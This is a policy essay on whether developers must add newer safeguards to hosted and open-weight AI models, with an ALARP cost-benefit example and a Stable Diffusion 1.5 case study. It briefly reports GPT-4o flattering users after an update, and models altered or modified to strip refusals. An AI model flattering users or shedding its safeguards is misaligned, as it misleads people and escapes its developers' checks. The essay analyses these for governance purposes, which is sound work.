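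The risk of installing a safeguard is a better argument. Installing a classifier doesn't injure anyone, but an update can make a model behave worse, as OpenAI found when GPT-4o began flattering its users. HSE has a rule for safety measures that create new risks. If the new risk comes from the same hazard, the duty-holder subtracts it from the measure's benefit. For example, a filter meant to stop poisonings might also block a parent asking what to do after a child has swallowed weedkiller. If the new risk comes from a different hazard, the duty-holder must control it separately, and should abandon the measure if the new risk would even then be greater than the original one.

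The developer therefore has to test the updated model for more than the fault the update was meant to fix. Current rules don't make clear when this testing is required. According to *Silent Updates* (2026), AI governance frameworks often refer to "material" or "substantial" changes without defining which ones require a new evaluation. The risk of regression is a good reason to test an update and keep the old version ready, but it seldom justifies withholding the update altogether.

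The developer chooses when to retire a hosted model and can change the date. This weakens what looks like its best excuse for not adding a safeguard, which is that hosted models often last little more than a year. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) describes how Google set a firm shutdown date of 31 March 2026 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, then, only weeks before that date, moved it to 1 June. A safeguard that seemed pointless in February would have had two more months of use.

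ONR accepts a short remaining life as an excuse only if the end date is irrevocably fixed. Most published dates for AI models would fail that test. Anthropic lists dates before which it will not retire a model, and Google publishes "earliest" shutdown dates. These dates help customers plan but don't limit how long a model will run.

### An example with six months left

Suppose a developer has firmly committed to retiring an old model in six months. Misuse causes $40 million of expected harm a year, or $20 million over those six months. The developer could spend $3 million adapting the classifier from its newest model, which would take two months and then remove 60% of the harm. During those two months, it could block all questions on the riskiest subjects, which would cost $0.5 million a month and remove 40% of the harm. Alternatively, it could withdraw the model immediately, which would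 cost $90 million.

| Response | Cost | Harm prevented | Cost divided by benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block risky subjects for the first two months | $1 million | $2.7 million | 0.4 |
| Add the classifier after two months | $3 million | $8 million | 0.4 |
| Block first, then replace the block with the classifier | $4 million | $10.7 million | 0.4 |
| Withdraw the model now | $90 million | $20 million | 4.5 |

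HSE requires duty-holders to choose the option, or combination of options, that leaves the least risk without grossly disproportionate cost. They may not choose an option that protects people less just because it is much cheaper.

If the disproportion factor is 3, the developer can refuse to withdraw the model, because 4.5 is more than 3, but it must block the risky subjects now and add the classifier when it is ready. If the factor is 10, the developer must withdraw the model.

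For factors between these two, the answer can depend on what withdrawal is compared with. HSE compares each option with the present situation, which gives a ratio of 4.5 for withdrawal. But a developer that was going to add the block and the classifier anyway might count only the additional $86 million that withdrawal would cost and the additional $9.3 million of harm it would prevent, a ratio of 9.2. At a factor of 5, the developer would have to withdraw the model under HSE's method but not under its own.

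If the model had only two months left, the classifier would be ready on the day the model shut down, so building it would be pointless. The block would still be compulsory because it would cost $1 million and bring $2.7 million of benefit. At a factor of 3, the classifier is compulsory if the model has at least about two and a half months left.

This gives developers a reason to announce retirements at short notice. A developer could avoid building the classifier by announcing a retirement 60 days away, but would still have to build it if it gave six months' notice. To prevent this, a regulator could count the period from the date the better safeguard became available, not from the date the developer announced the retirement.

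### How reliable are these numbers?

The disproportion factor of 3 is an assumption. Most people whom a misused chatbot could harm are members of the public, for whom John Locke suggested factors from about 2 to 10, so the case for using 3 here is not particularly strong. No court or regulator has set a factor for AI.

The cost of withdrawal may also be overstated, because HSE counts only costs that the duty-holder cannot recover, and a developer keeps the revenue from customers who move to its newer models. In Kim's study of software projects that had replaced a retired model and named the new one, only about 8% switched to another company. If the developer recovered a third of the $90 million from customers who stayed, the ratio would fall to 3, and the developer would have to withdraw the model even at the lower factor.

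However, other people's financial losses do not count under ALARP, so the ratio would still be 4.5 if a sudden withdrawal cost customers $200 million. Any danger to health or safety would count, for instance if a hospital relied on the model. ALARP is therefore a poor guide to whether to withdraw a popular model, and a regulator would need to consider customers' losses separately.

The estimate of harm is the least certain number in the calculation. HSE warns that the inputs to a cost-benefit analysis can be uncertain by a factor of three or more. Unless the duty-holder has used the most cautious values, HSE is not persuaded by a ratio that exceeds the disproportion factor by less than that margin. In the example, the ratio for withdrawal is 4.5, only one and a half times the disproportion factor of 3. If the harm were $60 million a year instead of $40 million, the ratio would be exactly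 3. An inspector should therefore not accept the calculation alone as a reason to keep the model running.

For AI, a factor of three would be an optimistic margin of error. An expected harm of $40 million a year could mean a 4 in 1,000 chance of a disaster costing $10 billion. If the true chance were ten times higher, the ratio for withdrawal would be 0.45, and the developer should obviously withdraw the model. If it were ten times lower, the ratio would be 45, and even the block and the classifier would cost nearly four times their benefit. Developers don't have the long record of accidents they would need to work out which figure is right.

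The calculation does not work for the most extreme risks. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would appear to be infinite. They think ALARP eases this problem, but it is hard to see how. Any cost divided by an infinite harm is zero, so every measure would be compulsory, including withdrawing every model. A developer would have to assign the harm a finite value or argue without numbers.

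The case for the temporary block and the classifier is much more robust than the case for or against withdrawal. At a factor of 3, the block and the classifier would still be required even if the true harm were only an eighth of the estimate.

### The case for a duty to upgrade

Usually only the developer of a hosted model can add a safeguard for all its users. Hospitals could have installed Microsoft's patch before WannaCry, but a customer who rents access to a model cannot make it safer for anyone else, and the people at risk may not be customers.

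Protecting only the newest model may achieve less than it seems to. Someone looking for dangerous help can try whichever model refuses least, which could be an older one that the same company still offers. The older model is probably less capable, which limits the damage, but it may still be capable enough to provide that help.

Competition is another reason to make the duty a legal one. O'Brien and colleagues warned that a company that withdraws a model for safety reasons could fall behind less careful rivals. A rule that applied to every developer would reduce that disadvantage.

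Several authors have proposed parts of such a duty. Feakins and colleagues come closest to the British approach. They argue that a developer should keep a safety case for a frontier model from the start of development until it is decommissioned, and use ALARP to decide which remaining risks to accept. They criticise existing work on AI safety cases for focusing on whether a model is safe to release. In their view, testing an aircraft doesn't make it safe unless the engineers also made careful decisions throughout its development.

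*Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) recommended considering ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") for high-risk AI systems. The European Commission had proposed reducing their risks "as far as possible". The paper objected that the level of risk society had to bear would then depend, in practice, on a vaguely defined state of the art. ALARP would instead make companies and regulators weigh costs and benefits openly. This is a good argument for ALARP over an automatic duty to install the newest safeguards.

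*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) suggests that developers use safety cases throughout a model's life to decide what further safeguards it needs. It also discusses letting regulators use them to check compliance, or to judge afterwards whether a developer was negligent.

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026) would rely on lawsuits instead. The institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, wrote the bill for US states to adopt. A court deciding whether a model was defective would consider whether the developer had maintained reasonable safeguards and had a process for updating or withdrawing the model in good time. The bill would cover any harm that occurred after it took effect, however old the model was.

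Under the bill, courts would judge a developer's conduct partly by the state of the art at the time of that conduct. The developer of a hosted model is still running it on the day of the harm, so a court could well judge an old model against the safeguards available that day. But the bill does not require any particular upgrade, and a developer that thought a lawsuit unlikely might still do nothing.

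### Safeguards change too quickly

A developer could object that AI safeguards improve so quickly that it would never finish upgrading. For example, about a year after publishing its first classifier system, Anthropic published one that needs substantially less compute. A developer that had just added the first system to several old models would have had to start again.

Buhl and colleagues think very specific commitments may be inappropriate for more capable future models, partly because safeguards are evolving rapidly. A law that named a particular kind of classifier could soon require developers to use an inferior one.

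ALARP already deals with part of this objection. The developer would compare the new system with its existing one, and could leave out the new one if the improvement was small and the cost grossly disproportionate to it.

Periodic reviews would deal with much of the rest. A developer could compare all its hosted models with current good practice every three to six months, about as often as Anthropic is due to publish its Risk Reports, instead of reacting to every new paper. ONR's ten-year interval would be too long, because almost no hosted model would stay in use long enough to be reviewed.

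Even six months between reviews could be too long for a model with six months left, so some discoveries should prompt an immediate review. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) says that developers will probably need to adapt a safety case when somebody finds a clever jailbreak or another step towards causing harm becomes easier. Buhl and colleagues give an example of a safety case that allows for a year of expected improvements in how people use the model. The developer has to write a new case once that allowance runs out.

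### Customers need stability

Researchers, like businesses that pin a version, need a model to stay the same. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes that shutting down or modifying a model conflicts with the stability needed to repeat another researcher's experiment.

Kim's study gives some idea of how quickly programmers replace a retired model. Kim searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for changes that moved software away from retired models, and compared their dates with the official shutdown dates. After correcting for false matches, Kim estimated that 82% of the changes came after the shutdown. The median change was 39 days late.

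Some programs failed without reporting an error, including a dog-breed identification app that returned "Golden Retriever" every time. Repairs were usually small, with a median of six added lines for simple programs but nearly 700 for programs that used a fine-tuned model.

The 82% figure overstates the damage, because not every late change repaired something broken. Two people who read a sample of the late changes classed 40% as repairs to working products and 45% as planned changes that mentioned no failure. The study also covers only public code, and large businesses may prepare better than hobbyists.

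Longer notice seems to help customers switch before a shutdown. The Anthropic models had 60 to 114 days' notice, and about 89% of the changes away from them came after the shutdown. For an OpenAI service that closed after a year's notice, the figure was about 13%. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because customers had to rewrite their software to leave that service, which may have made them plan ahead. One OpenAI model had six months' notice, and 97% of the changes still came after the shutdown.

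This evidence is a much stronger argument against sudden withdrawal than against upgrading. Adding a classifier doesn't change the model's name or weights, so most software should keep working. The developer can first run the classifier without blocking anything, tell customers which of their requests it would have blocked, and correct its worst mistakes. Retraining the model is more disruptive, so a developer that can do either should usually prefer the classifier.

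Researchers and essential services may need the unmodified model for longer. The developer could keep it available to approved users, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest, so that a university could repeat its experiment after the public had lost access. Some risk would remain, since a criminal might take over an approved account, but far fewer people could misuse the model.

### Upgrading old models takes time from new ones

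Engineers who spend two months adapting a classifier for an old model cannot use that time to protect its successor. The successor may be far more capable and have many more users, so the same work could prevent more harm there. If developers must constantly improve every model they have ever released, they might end up protecting all of them badly.

British law would give this objection limited weight. ONR ignores whether an operator can afford a measure, but accepts that the operator's priorities and capacity to do the work can sometimes count as part of the "time" or "trouble" involved. A real shortage of specialists might therefore justify a delay, but wanting to spend the money on a more profitable model would not.

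The developer may also have an option that needs few engineers. In the example, keeping the temporary block for all six months would cost $3 million and prevent $8 million of harm, the same as the classifier alone. The developer could leave its specialists working on the new model and still prevent much of the harm from the old one. Customers with legitimate questions about the blocked subjects would bear part of the cost, because they would have to go without answers or switch to another model.

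A duty to upgrade would make old models more expensive to keep, so some developers would retire them sooner. Earlier retirement would reduce the risk, but it would also break more software in the way Kim found. This seems to be the duty's most serious drawback. It is a reason to require only upgrades that clearly pass the test, and to make developers give proper notice when they retire a model instead.

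### Interim measures and fixed deadlines

In its advice on choosing between options, ONR says an operator can sometimes reduce the risk early with a simple measure while it prepares a more complete one. The developer of a hosted model might block a few subjects, lower the limit on requests or check who is using the model. It could then take the time to test a classifier properly.

Each stage needs its own deadline, because people can dispute what "as soon as reasonably practicable" means. *The Law of Stop* (2026) quotes a short deadline already in the EU AI Act, which allows 15 working days for dealing with a risky system. In the example, the temporary block would easily meet that deadline, but the classifier would miss it. The Act also requires businesses that use a high-risk system to suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk, so customers cannot always wait for the developer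 to act.

A reasonable rule for hosted models might give developers a few days to impose a temporary restriction and two or three months to add a classifier that already works on another model. Retraining would need longer. The regulator could extend the deadline for the update if tests showed that it had made the model worse, as long as the temporary restriction stayed in place.

Expected harm continues during a grace period. In the example, it is $3.3 million a month without any safeguard and $2 million a month with the temporary block. Six months' notice before a withdrawal would be far too long for a model whose risk was intolerable. The developer should instead stop running such a model, as is the practice for nuclear plants, unless stopping would be more dangerous.

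The deadline also has to be firm. Kim found that customers left Gemini 2.0 Flash at a fairly steady rate, with no rush before either its original shutdown date or the later one. Customers may not have taken a movable date very seriously, though other explanations are possible. A regulator shouldn't rely on a movable date either. If a developer leaves out a safeguard because it is about to retire a model, and then postpones the retirement, it should have to take the model offline until the safeguard is ready.

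## What control remains after open weights are released?

A developer can take a hosted model offline if it turns out to be dangerous, but a developer that has published a model's weights mostly has to persuade other people to act. How well this works depends on where copies of the weights are.

The weights of a popular model spread quickly. People download them from the developer's page, often on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. Some post copies elsewhere, compress the weights to fit on a laptop, or train the model further and publish the result. Cloud companies run the model for paying customers, and businesses build it into products that run on their own machines.

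| Where the file is | What the developer can still do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own page | Stop downloads, require registration, or post a warning or safer version | Retrieve copies people already have |
| Copies on hosting sites | Ask the site or the person who posted the copy to remove it | Insist on removal, unless the copy breaks the licence or the site's rules |
| Compressed copies | Ask the groups that make them to switch to a safer version | Replace the files itself |
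| Derivative models | Contact makers who name the original model | Find all the others, or change any of them |
| Cloud services | Ask the host to add a filter or drop the model, or require it by contract | Control hosts that need no contract |
| Private machines | Publish warnings, filters and safer versions | Switch the old model off, or see who still uses it |

### Gates and withdrawals

Some developers "gate" their models, requiring users to accept conditions or share their details before downloading. Meta does this for many of its Llama models. If the developer collects contact details, it can warn those users when it discovers a fault.

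Most open-weight developers have no such list. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that gated models made up only about 3.6% of downloads across 851,000 models on Hugging Face. A gate also controls only the first download, because anyone who gets through it can share the file.

Removing the weights from the developer's page is still worthwhile. The UK AI Security Institute says that halting downloads can slow a model's spread, although the release can't be reversed. This probably helps most in the first days, before many copies exist. A March 2026 survey by Casper and colleagues put downloads of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at over 3 million a month. Stopping those downloads would have kept the model from some new users, but others would have found a copy elsewhere, as people did with the image model Stable Diffusion 1.5.

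### Do licences restrain anyone?

A licence sets the terms on which people may use the weights, wherever they get them. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) examined the licences of the top 500 open models. About 61% had permissive licences such as Apache or MIT, which let people use a model for any purpose. Another 18% or so had custom licences with acceptable-use rules, and Google's Gemma models, about 3% of the total, had a separate use policy.

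Under a permissive licence, the developer has almost no terms to enforce when a better safeguard appears. The Apache licence, which covers 223 of the 500 models, is expressly perpetual and irrevocable. The developer can put stricter terms on its next model but cannot withdraw permission to use the old one.

Developers can use a licence to ask users to upgrade. CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, an early licence for image models, required users to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version. A company with a legal department might well comply, but the developer would seldom know which users had not.

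Licence restrictions also tend to disappear as people reuse a model. In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) traced models from Hugging Face into applications on GitHub. Applications kept AI-specific licences in only 4.2% of these steps, and in about 78% of cases they had a permissive licence instead. StarCoder, a model that writes computer code, has an AI-specific licence, but 314 of the 321 applications that used it and declared a licence had dropped StarCoder's. An earlier study, *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025), found that only 0.4% of software projects kept the obligations of the AI licences on their models.

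Both studies probably overstate how often people break the rules. Jewitt and colleagues compared licence labels, and a programmer can sometimes license an application's code differently from the model inside it without breaking the model's licence. But the next person to reuse the application may never learn that the model's developer forbade certain uses, such as surveillance.

Courts enforce ordinary software licences. Jewitt and colleagues cite a Milan court's ruling that breaking a licence's terms ended the right to use the code, so distributing it commercially was an infringement. There seems to be no comparable judgment against anyone for using an open-weight model for a forbidden purpose. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but people allegedly used its models for Chinese military purposes. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) gives this as an example of how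 hard such terms are to enforce.

A licence is most useful against a large company that can be sued and has a reputation to protect. It does much less to stop a criminal, who is already breaking more serious laws.

### Compressed copies

Many people download models from someone other than the developer. The original file is often too large for a home computer, so volunteers publish compressed copies that store each weight less precisely. Longpre and colleagues found that three groups, which mainly repackage other people's models, accounted for more than 22% of downloads of new models in the year to August 2025.

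*Darwin Family* (2026) reports that by 22 April 2026, people had downloaded the official files for one small family of models about 33,000 times and versions published by others, mostly compressed, about 63,600 times. If the developer had added a safeguard to the official files, roughly two-thirds of those downloads would have missed it unless the other publishers had updated their versions too.

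Because a few groups publish so many of these copies, the developer at least knows whom to contact. It could send them a safer version and explain what was wrong with the old one. They would not have to switch, but contacting three groups is far easier than contacting everyone who uses their files.

### Derivative models

People also keep building new models from old ones. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open language models and their derivatives. It found that 11% of new derivatives in February 2026 were still based on Llama models, although Meta had released few models over the previous year. A weakness in an old Llama model could therefore appear in a product launched long after Meta has stopped working on that model.

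On Hugging Face, the maker of a derivative model can list the model it came from. The original developer can use these listings to find the makers and tell them about a fault, but some makers leave the field blank or publish elsewhere.

Researchers are developing ways to trace a model from its weights. Casper and colleagues say that charting all of Hugging Face with current methods would require millions of comparisons between pairs of models. The methods also work less well on models that combine several others or whose makers deliberately hide their origins. The UK AI Security Institute compares tracing to fingerprinting in criminal investigations, which is useful even though people can get around it. The institute expects the main obstacle to be getting hosting sites to adopt the methods.

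### What hosting sites can remove

Unlike the original developer, a hosting site can delete a model file without its maker's agreement. But the site has to find the file first, and Casper and colleagues note that sites such as Hugging Face can struggle to identify and remove models that break the sites' rules.

In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper said that a simple search of Hugging Face found about 7,000 models that people had deliberately altered to remove safeguards. Some of these may comply with the site's rules, since researchers and novelists can have good reasons for wanting a model that refuses fewer requests. A developer has a weak case against an altered model if the developer's own licence allowed the change.

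Copyright owners have sometimes had more success. In 2023 the Danish Rights Alliance forced the withdrawal of Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books. Developers had already trained AI models on it, and deleting the collection did not change those models, just as deleting an old model does not change its derivatives.

### Protections inside the weights

Safeguards trained into a model stay in every copy of it until someone removes them. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* describes a 2026 study by the university and FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI security. The team tested 21 leading open-weight models and bypassed the built-in protections of every one by modifying the model.

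The 21 models may not be equally dangerous, since removing a model's refusals does not give it knowledge that its developer filtered out of the training data. But the result limits what a developer can achieve by re-releasing an old model with more refusal training. Doing so would mainly help prevent accidents.

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute rated a range of measures for open-weight models, describing the ratings as their best guesses. Two of the measures they considered most important were careful selection of training data and audits in which testers have full access to the weights and can try modifying the model. Both are most useful before release. The measures they list for after release include withdrawing a model and replacing it with a safer one, so that the old version becomes obsolete sooner.

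Few developers say that they do much of this. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded model families released in 2025:

- six mentioned selecting training data for safety, some in only a sentence or two;
- one, for OpenAI's gpt-oss, described testing what happened when people retrained the model for harmful purposes; and
- none mentioned training the model to resist tampering, releasing it in stages or making it easier to trace.

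Some developers may have taken these measures without reporting them. Those that did not take them will find it difficult to compensate for that now.

### Do users move to newer versions?

Publishing a successor is probably the developer's best remaining option, because people often want a better model even if they don't care about its safeguards. The download figures are mixed, however. These are Lambert and Brand's totals up to 23 May 2026:

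| Older model | Downloads | Newer model | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 58.7 million | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 | 31.3 million |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24.8 million | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 8.8 million |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 133.8 million | Qwen3-8B | 63 million |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 42 million | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 152.4 million |

In three of the four pairs, the older model has far more downloads, partly because it has had longer to collect them. The totals therefore do not show how many people choose it today. Llama 3.1 is the exception, with far more downloads than the model it replaced. None of the newer models was simply a safety update, and an update that only made a model refuse more might attract fewer people.

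Downloads are also a poor measure of use. Longpre and colleagues found that software often fetches old models automatically. One popular program for running AI models downloads a small, old one every time its programmers test a change, though hardly anyone uses that model for real work. Download counts can also understate use, because a company may download a model once and serve millions of customers with it.

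*When AI Models Become Dependencies* (Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues, 2026) followed 323 software projects that used open models. Of the 2,814 release-to-release updates it examined, only 406 changed the project's models. Projects changed their ordinary software components about three times as often. They also tended to add new models without removing old ones, so a project may adopt a safer successor and still run its predecessor.

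The way developers publish new versions may make this worse. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) found that developers often give each version a separate page. A program that loads the old model by name will keep loading it, and the program's owner may not notice the newer one.

A developer could instead put the safer weights on the old page under the old name. Programs that fetch the latest file from that page would then get the new version, which is the closest thing to an automatic update for open weights. This would reach many of the automated downloads that make the download figures hard to interpret. Like changing a hosted model without warning, it might break somebody's product. It would also miss anyone who had saved a copy or set their software to use a particular version.

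### Guard models

Several developers offer separate classifiers, often called guard models, for use with open weights, including Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, IBM's Granite Guardian and NVIDIA's NemoGuard. A developer can release a better guard model years after the main model, though people may have to adjust the guard model to work with an older main model.

Some people clearly want filters. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of about two million models on Hugging Face, found that the most downloaded was a classifier that detects sexual images. Automated downloads may have inflated its total, but businesses that let the public post pictures have an obvious use for it.

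Guard models are therefore a good retrofit for willing users, but the developer gets little information about who has installed one.

### Cloud services

A cloud company that runs an open-weight model has nearly as much control over its own copy as a developer has over a model it hosts itself. The company can put a classifier in front of the model, check who its customers are, or stop offering the model. One decision by a large host can protect thousands of customers who would never have installed a filter themselves.

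The developer usually cannot make that decision for the host. Under a permissive licence, a cloud company can offer the model without asking anyone. It may also keep its own copy of the weights, as Lambert and Brand point out, so removing the file from Hugging Face might not interrupt the service.

A stricter licence gives the developer more influence. According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), some newer licences from Chinese developers require certain large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement. Such an agreement could oblige a cloud company to install new safeguards within a set time, or to withdraw a model at the developer's request. Developers seem to want these agreements mainly for the money, and there is little public evidence that they use them for safety.

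Old models can disappear from cloud services quickly for commercial reasons. Lambert and Brand looked at OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to models run by many companies. Among the ten most used open models each month, Llama's share of the text processed fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August. Llama may still have had some users there, since the figures leave out models below the top ten, but most of its customers apparently switched, which people who rent a model can do by changing a setting.

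A cloud customer who dislikes a new filter can easily switch to a host without one, so the developer would need most of the major hosts to cooperate. Even then, some customers could download the weights and run the model themselves.

### Chinese models in American companies

Once a model is on a company's own machines, outsiders may not know it is there. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They warned that if the models became established, removing them would take several years and cost taxpayers billions (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

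The chairs based this warning largely on what happened with Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese makers of telecoms equipment. A House committee called their equipment a threat in 2012, but small American phone companies kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairs argue that AI models could be worse in one respect, because people can rename a model and build it into other products without saying where it came from.

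Their own evidence suggests that replacing a known model takes less time than that. The report's foreword says replacement can take months. DoorDash, a food delivery company that had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families, told the committees that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, but that it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. IANS reports these details in *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

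Finding the models may take much longer. Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool, built its main model on one from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. The public learned this only when an independent programmer identified the original model. Airbnb and DoorDash had no commercial agreements with Chinese developers and had paid them nothing, so there were no invoices to check. The estimate of several years seems plausible for the whole economy, even if most individual replacements are quick.

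The chairs were mainly worried about Chinese influence, cyberattacks and dependence on Chinese technology. But any developer that wanted to replace an unsafe old model would face the same difficulty, and would have less power than a congressional committee to demand answers. The chairs proposed an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product and where they came from. With such a list, a company that heard about a dangerous fault in a model could at least check whether its products were affected.

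### What users gain from the developer's loss of control

The features that make open weights hard to retrofit also make them useful. Researchers can examine the weights without needing the developer to give permission or keep the model unchanged. Casper and colleagues say that the release of DeepSeek-R1 allowed independent safety research on a model close to the most advanced of its time. The Waterloo team also needed the weights to test the effects of modifying them. Sirisha Rambhatla, a Waterloo professor who worked on the study, called open-weight models "essential to AI research and accountability", though she found the results sobering.

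Privacy is another benefit, since a hospital can use a model on patients' records without sending the records to an AI company. Airbnb runs its versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, where they summarise about 250,000 customer support cases and calls a day. The House chairs accepted that running Chinese models in the US substantially reduces the risk of sending users' data directly to China.

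A company with its own copy is also protected if the developer raises the price, goes bankrupt or retires the model at two months' notice. The House chairs say that China has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If it did, American companies could keep using the ones they had already downloaded. Özcan and colleagues point out that studies of the economic value of advanced open models are scarce, so nobody can reliably estimate what these benefits are worth.

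A developer could regain some control by building a remote off switch into its software for running the model, but anyone with the weights could probably run them with different software. A switch that worked would also take away much of what users value about open weights, because they would depend on the developer again. A model that needed online approval from the developer could not run on a hospital computer with no internet connection.

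Most of these benefits do not depend on keeping the old version. The hospital would have just as much privacy with a safer successor on the same computer, if the successor did the work well enough and was small enough to run there. Researchers trying to repeat an experiment do need the original, and a business whose product relies on its quirks might too. Many other users would lose very little by switching, but someone would have to tell them there was a reason to.

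## What did withdrawing Stable Diffusion 1.5 achieve?

Stable Diffusion 1.5 makes pictures from written descriptions. In August 2024 it was the most popular image generator on Hugging Face, with over 6 million downloads in a month. Runway, the company that had published the weights, took them down at the end of August. Eight months earlier, a researcher had reported that the model's training data included child sexual abuse material.

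Runway could not retrieve the copies people already had, but the aftermath gives some idea of what withdrawing a model can still do once it has spread.

### The release in 2022

Runway published version 1.5 in October 2022, building on work with researchers at Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich. Stability AI, the company that had supplied the computing power, asked Hugging Face to remove the model, calling the release a leak of its intellectual property. Hugging Face employee julien-c announced the request publicly in *Legal issue(s)*. Runway's chief executive denied any breach, and Stability AI soon dropped the request.

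This was probably the best chance to stop version 1.5 from spreading, but the request was about ownership, and earlier versions were already public. The licence, CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, also gave everyone a perpetual, irrevocable right to copy and distribute the model.

The model came with a filter for sexual images, which users could switch off. Its description, reproduced in Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, warned that the training data contained adult material and that the model was "not fit for product use" without further safety measures.

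### How the researchers checked images they could not look at

The training images came from LAION-5B, a public list of about 5.8 billion links to images on the web, with their captions. LAION, the non-profit that compiled the list, did not distribute the images, so developers downloaded them using the links.

In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023), David Thiel searched the list for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Thiel was chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a university group that studied online harms. He found 3,226 suspected items, and outside organisations validated 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*.

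The law does not allow researchers to go looking for such images, so Thiel's team never viewed or downloaded any. Thiel told Hendrix (2023), in an interview published as *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, that the team instead sent PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service, the links that LAION's own software had rated most likely to be sexual. PhotoDNA fetched each image, calculated a kind of fingerprint and compared it with those of known abuse images. The team passed any matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff may view them. The team then searched the list for entries resembling the confirmed ones and put those through the same checks. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* adds that the researchers reported their matches to the American clearing house for such material.

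The true number is uncertain. About 30% of the links the team checked no longer worked, and Thiel's "gut feeling" was that the total could be two to five times what they had found. LAION later disputed the higher estimates. It compared its list with more than 16 million fingerprints of known images and links, and found 2,236 matches, including Thiel's 1,008. Many of these links were probably dead, so LAION (2024) calls 2,236 an upper bound. That is a reasonable bound for material that child protection groups already knew about, but the comparison could not detect images new to them.

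It is also unclear how many of these images the model learned from. Its developers trained it on the part of the list with English captions, then on smaller selections of it. When LAION searched for the fingerprints that Thiel supplied, only 788 of the 1,714 matches were in the English part.

The training data contained adult pornography and ordinary photographs of children as well as abuse images, and a model that has learned from the first two may be able to combine them to produce new abuse images. Thiel wrote that the abuse images in the data "likely" had some influence too, but did not claim they were the main reason the model could produce more. Thiel was also concerned that some of them appeared repeatedly, which could reinforce the likenesses of particular victims. Removing the known abuse images before training would therefore have been right, but probably wouldn't have made the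 model safe.

### Cleaning the list

LAION took its datasets down on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published the report. LAION complained that it had learned of the findings from a journalist, although Stanford had known about the problem for weeks or months. Security researchers normally warn a software company before publishing a flaw, so that it has time to prepare a fix. With earlier notice, LAION could have removed the datasets sooner.

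Deleting a few thousand links was harder than Thiel had expected, because anyone with the old list could compare it with the corrected one and see which links led to child abuse images. LAION therefore removed tens of millions of other links at the same time to hide the illegal ones among them.

LAION published a cleaned list, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024. LAION had removed all 2,236 matched links, leaving about 5.5 billion. People who still had the old list, or images downloaded from it, could delete everything missing from the new version without learning which items were illegal. LAION urged them to do this but could not force them to.

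### Why nobody could clean the model

People who had downloaded the model had no such option. The only reliable remedy was a new model trained on cleaner data.

Stability AI had already released such a replacement, Stable Diffusion 2.0, in November 2022, a month after version 1.5, and had filtered adult content out of its training data. On Civitai, a site for sharing image models, *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found 37,075 models tagged as sexual that people had built on version 1, and only 186 built on version 2.

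That comparison probably overstates the filter's effect, because version 2 was unpopular for every purpose. The ratios in the same study imply that people had built only about 900 non-sexual models on version 2, against some 75,000 on version 1. Sexual models still made up a smaller share on version 2, with about one for every five others, compared with one for every two on version 1. Filtering seems to have helped, but most people stayed with the older model. Some said they had rejected version 2 because it could not produce sexual images.

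Stability AI's next major model, SDXL, appeared in July 2023, and people built many sexual versions of it. Kamachee and colleagues suspect that the company had gone back to training on sexual material. Stability AI says it has used filtered data and strong safeguards in its later models.

### Eight months to remove a page

Thiel's report recommended that distribution of models based on version 1.5 stop where feasible, unless they had safety measures. Thiel wanted legitimate sites to stop offering the model, but did not expect it to disappear entirely. Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian Centre for Child Protection said "We can't take that back," because so many people had the model on their own machines (O'Brien and Hadero, 2023, *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures*).

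For months, the main sites hosting Stable Diffusion 1.5 kept it available. In August 2024 two AI safety specialists, David Evan Harris and David Willner, asked Hugging Face and Civitai why they still hosted the model. Harris also contacted Runway. Days later, on 29 August, Runway removed the model from Hugging Face, calling this a "planned deprecation of research models and code that have not been actively maintained", according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. The statement did not mention the Stanford findings.

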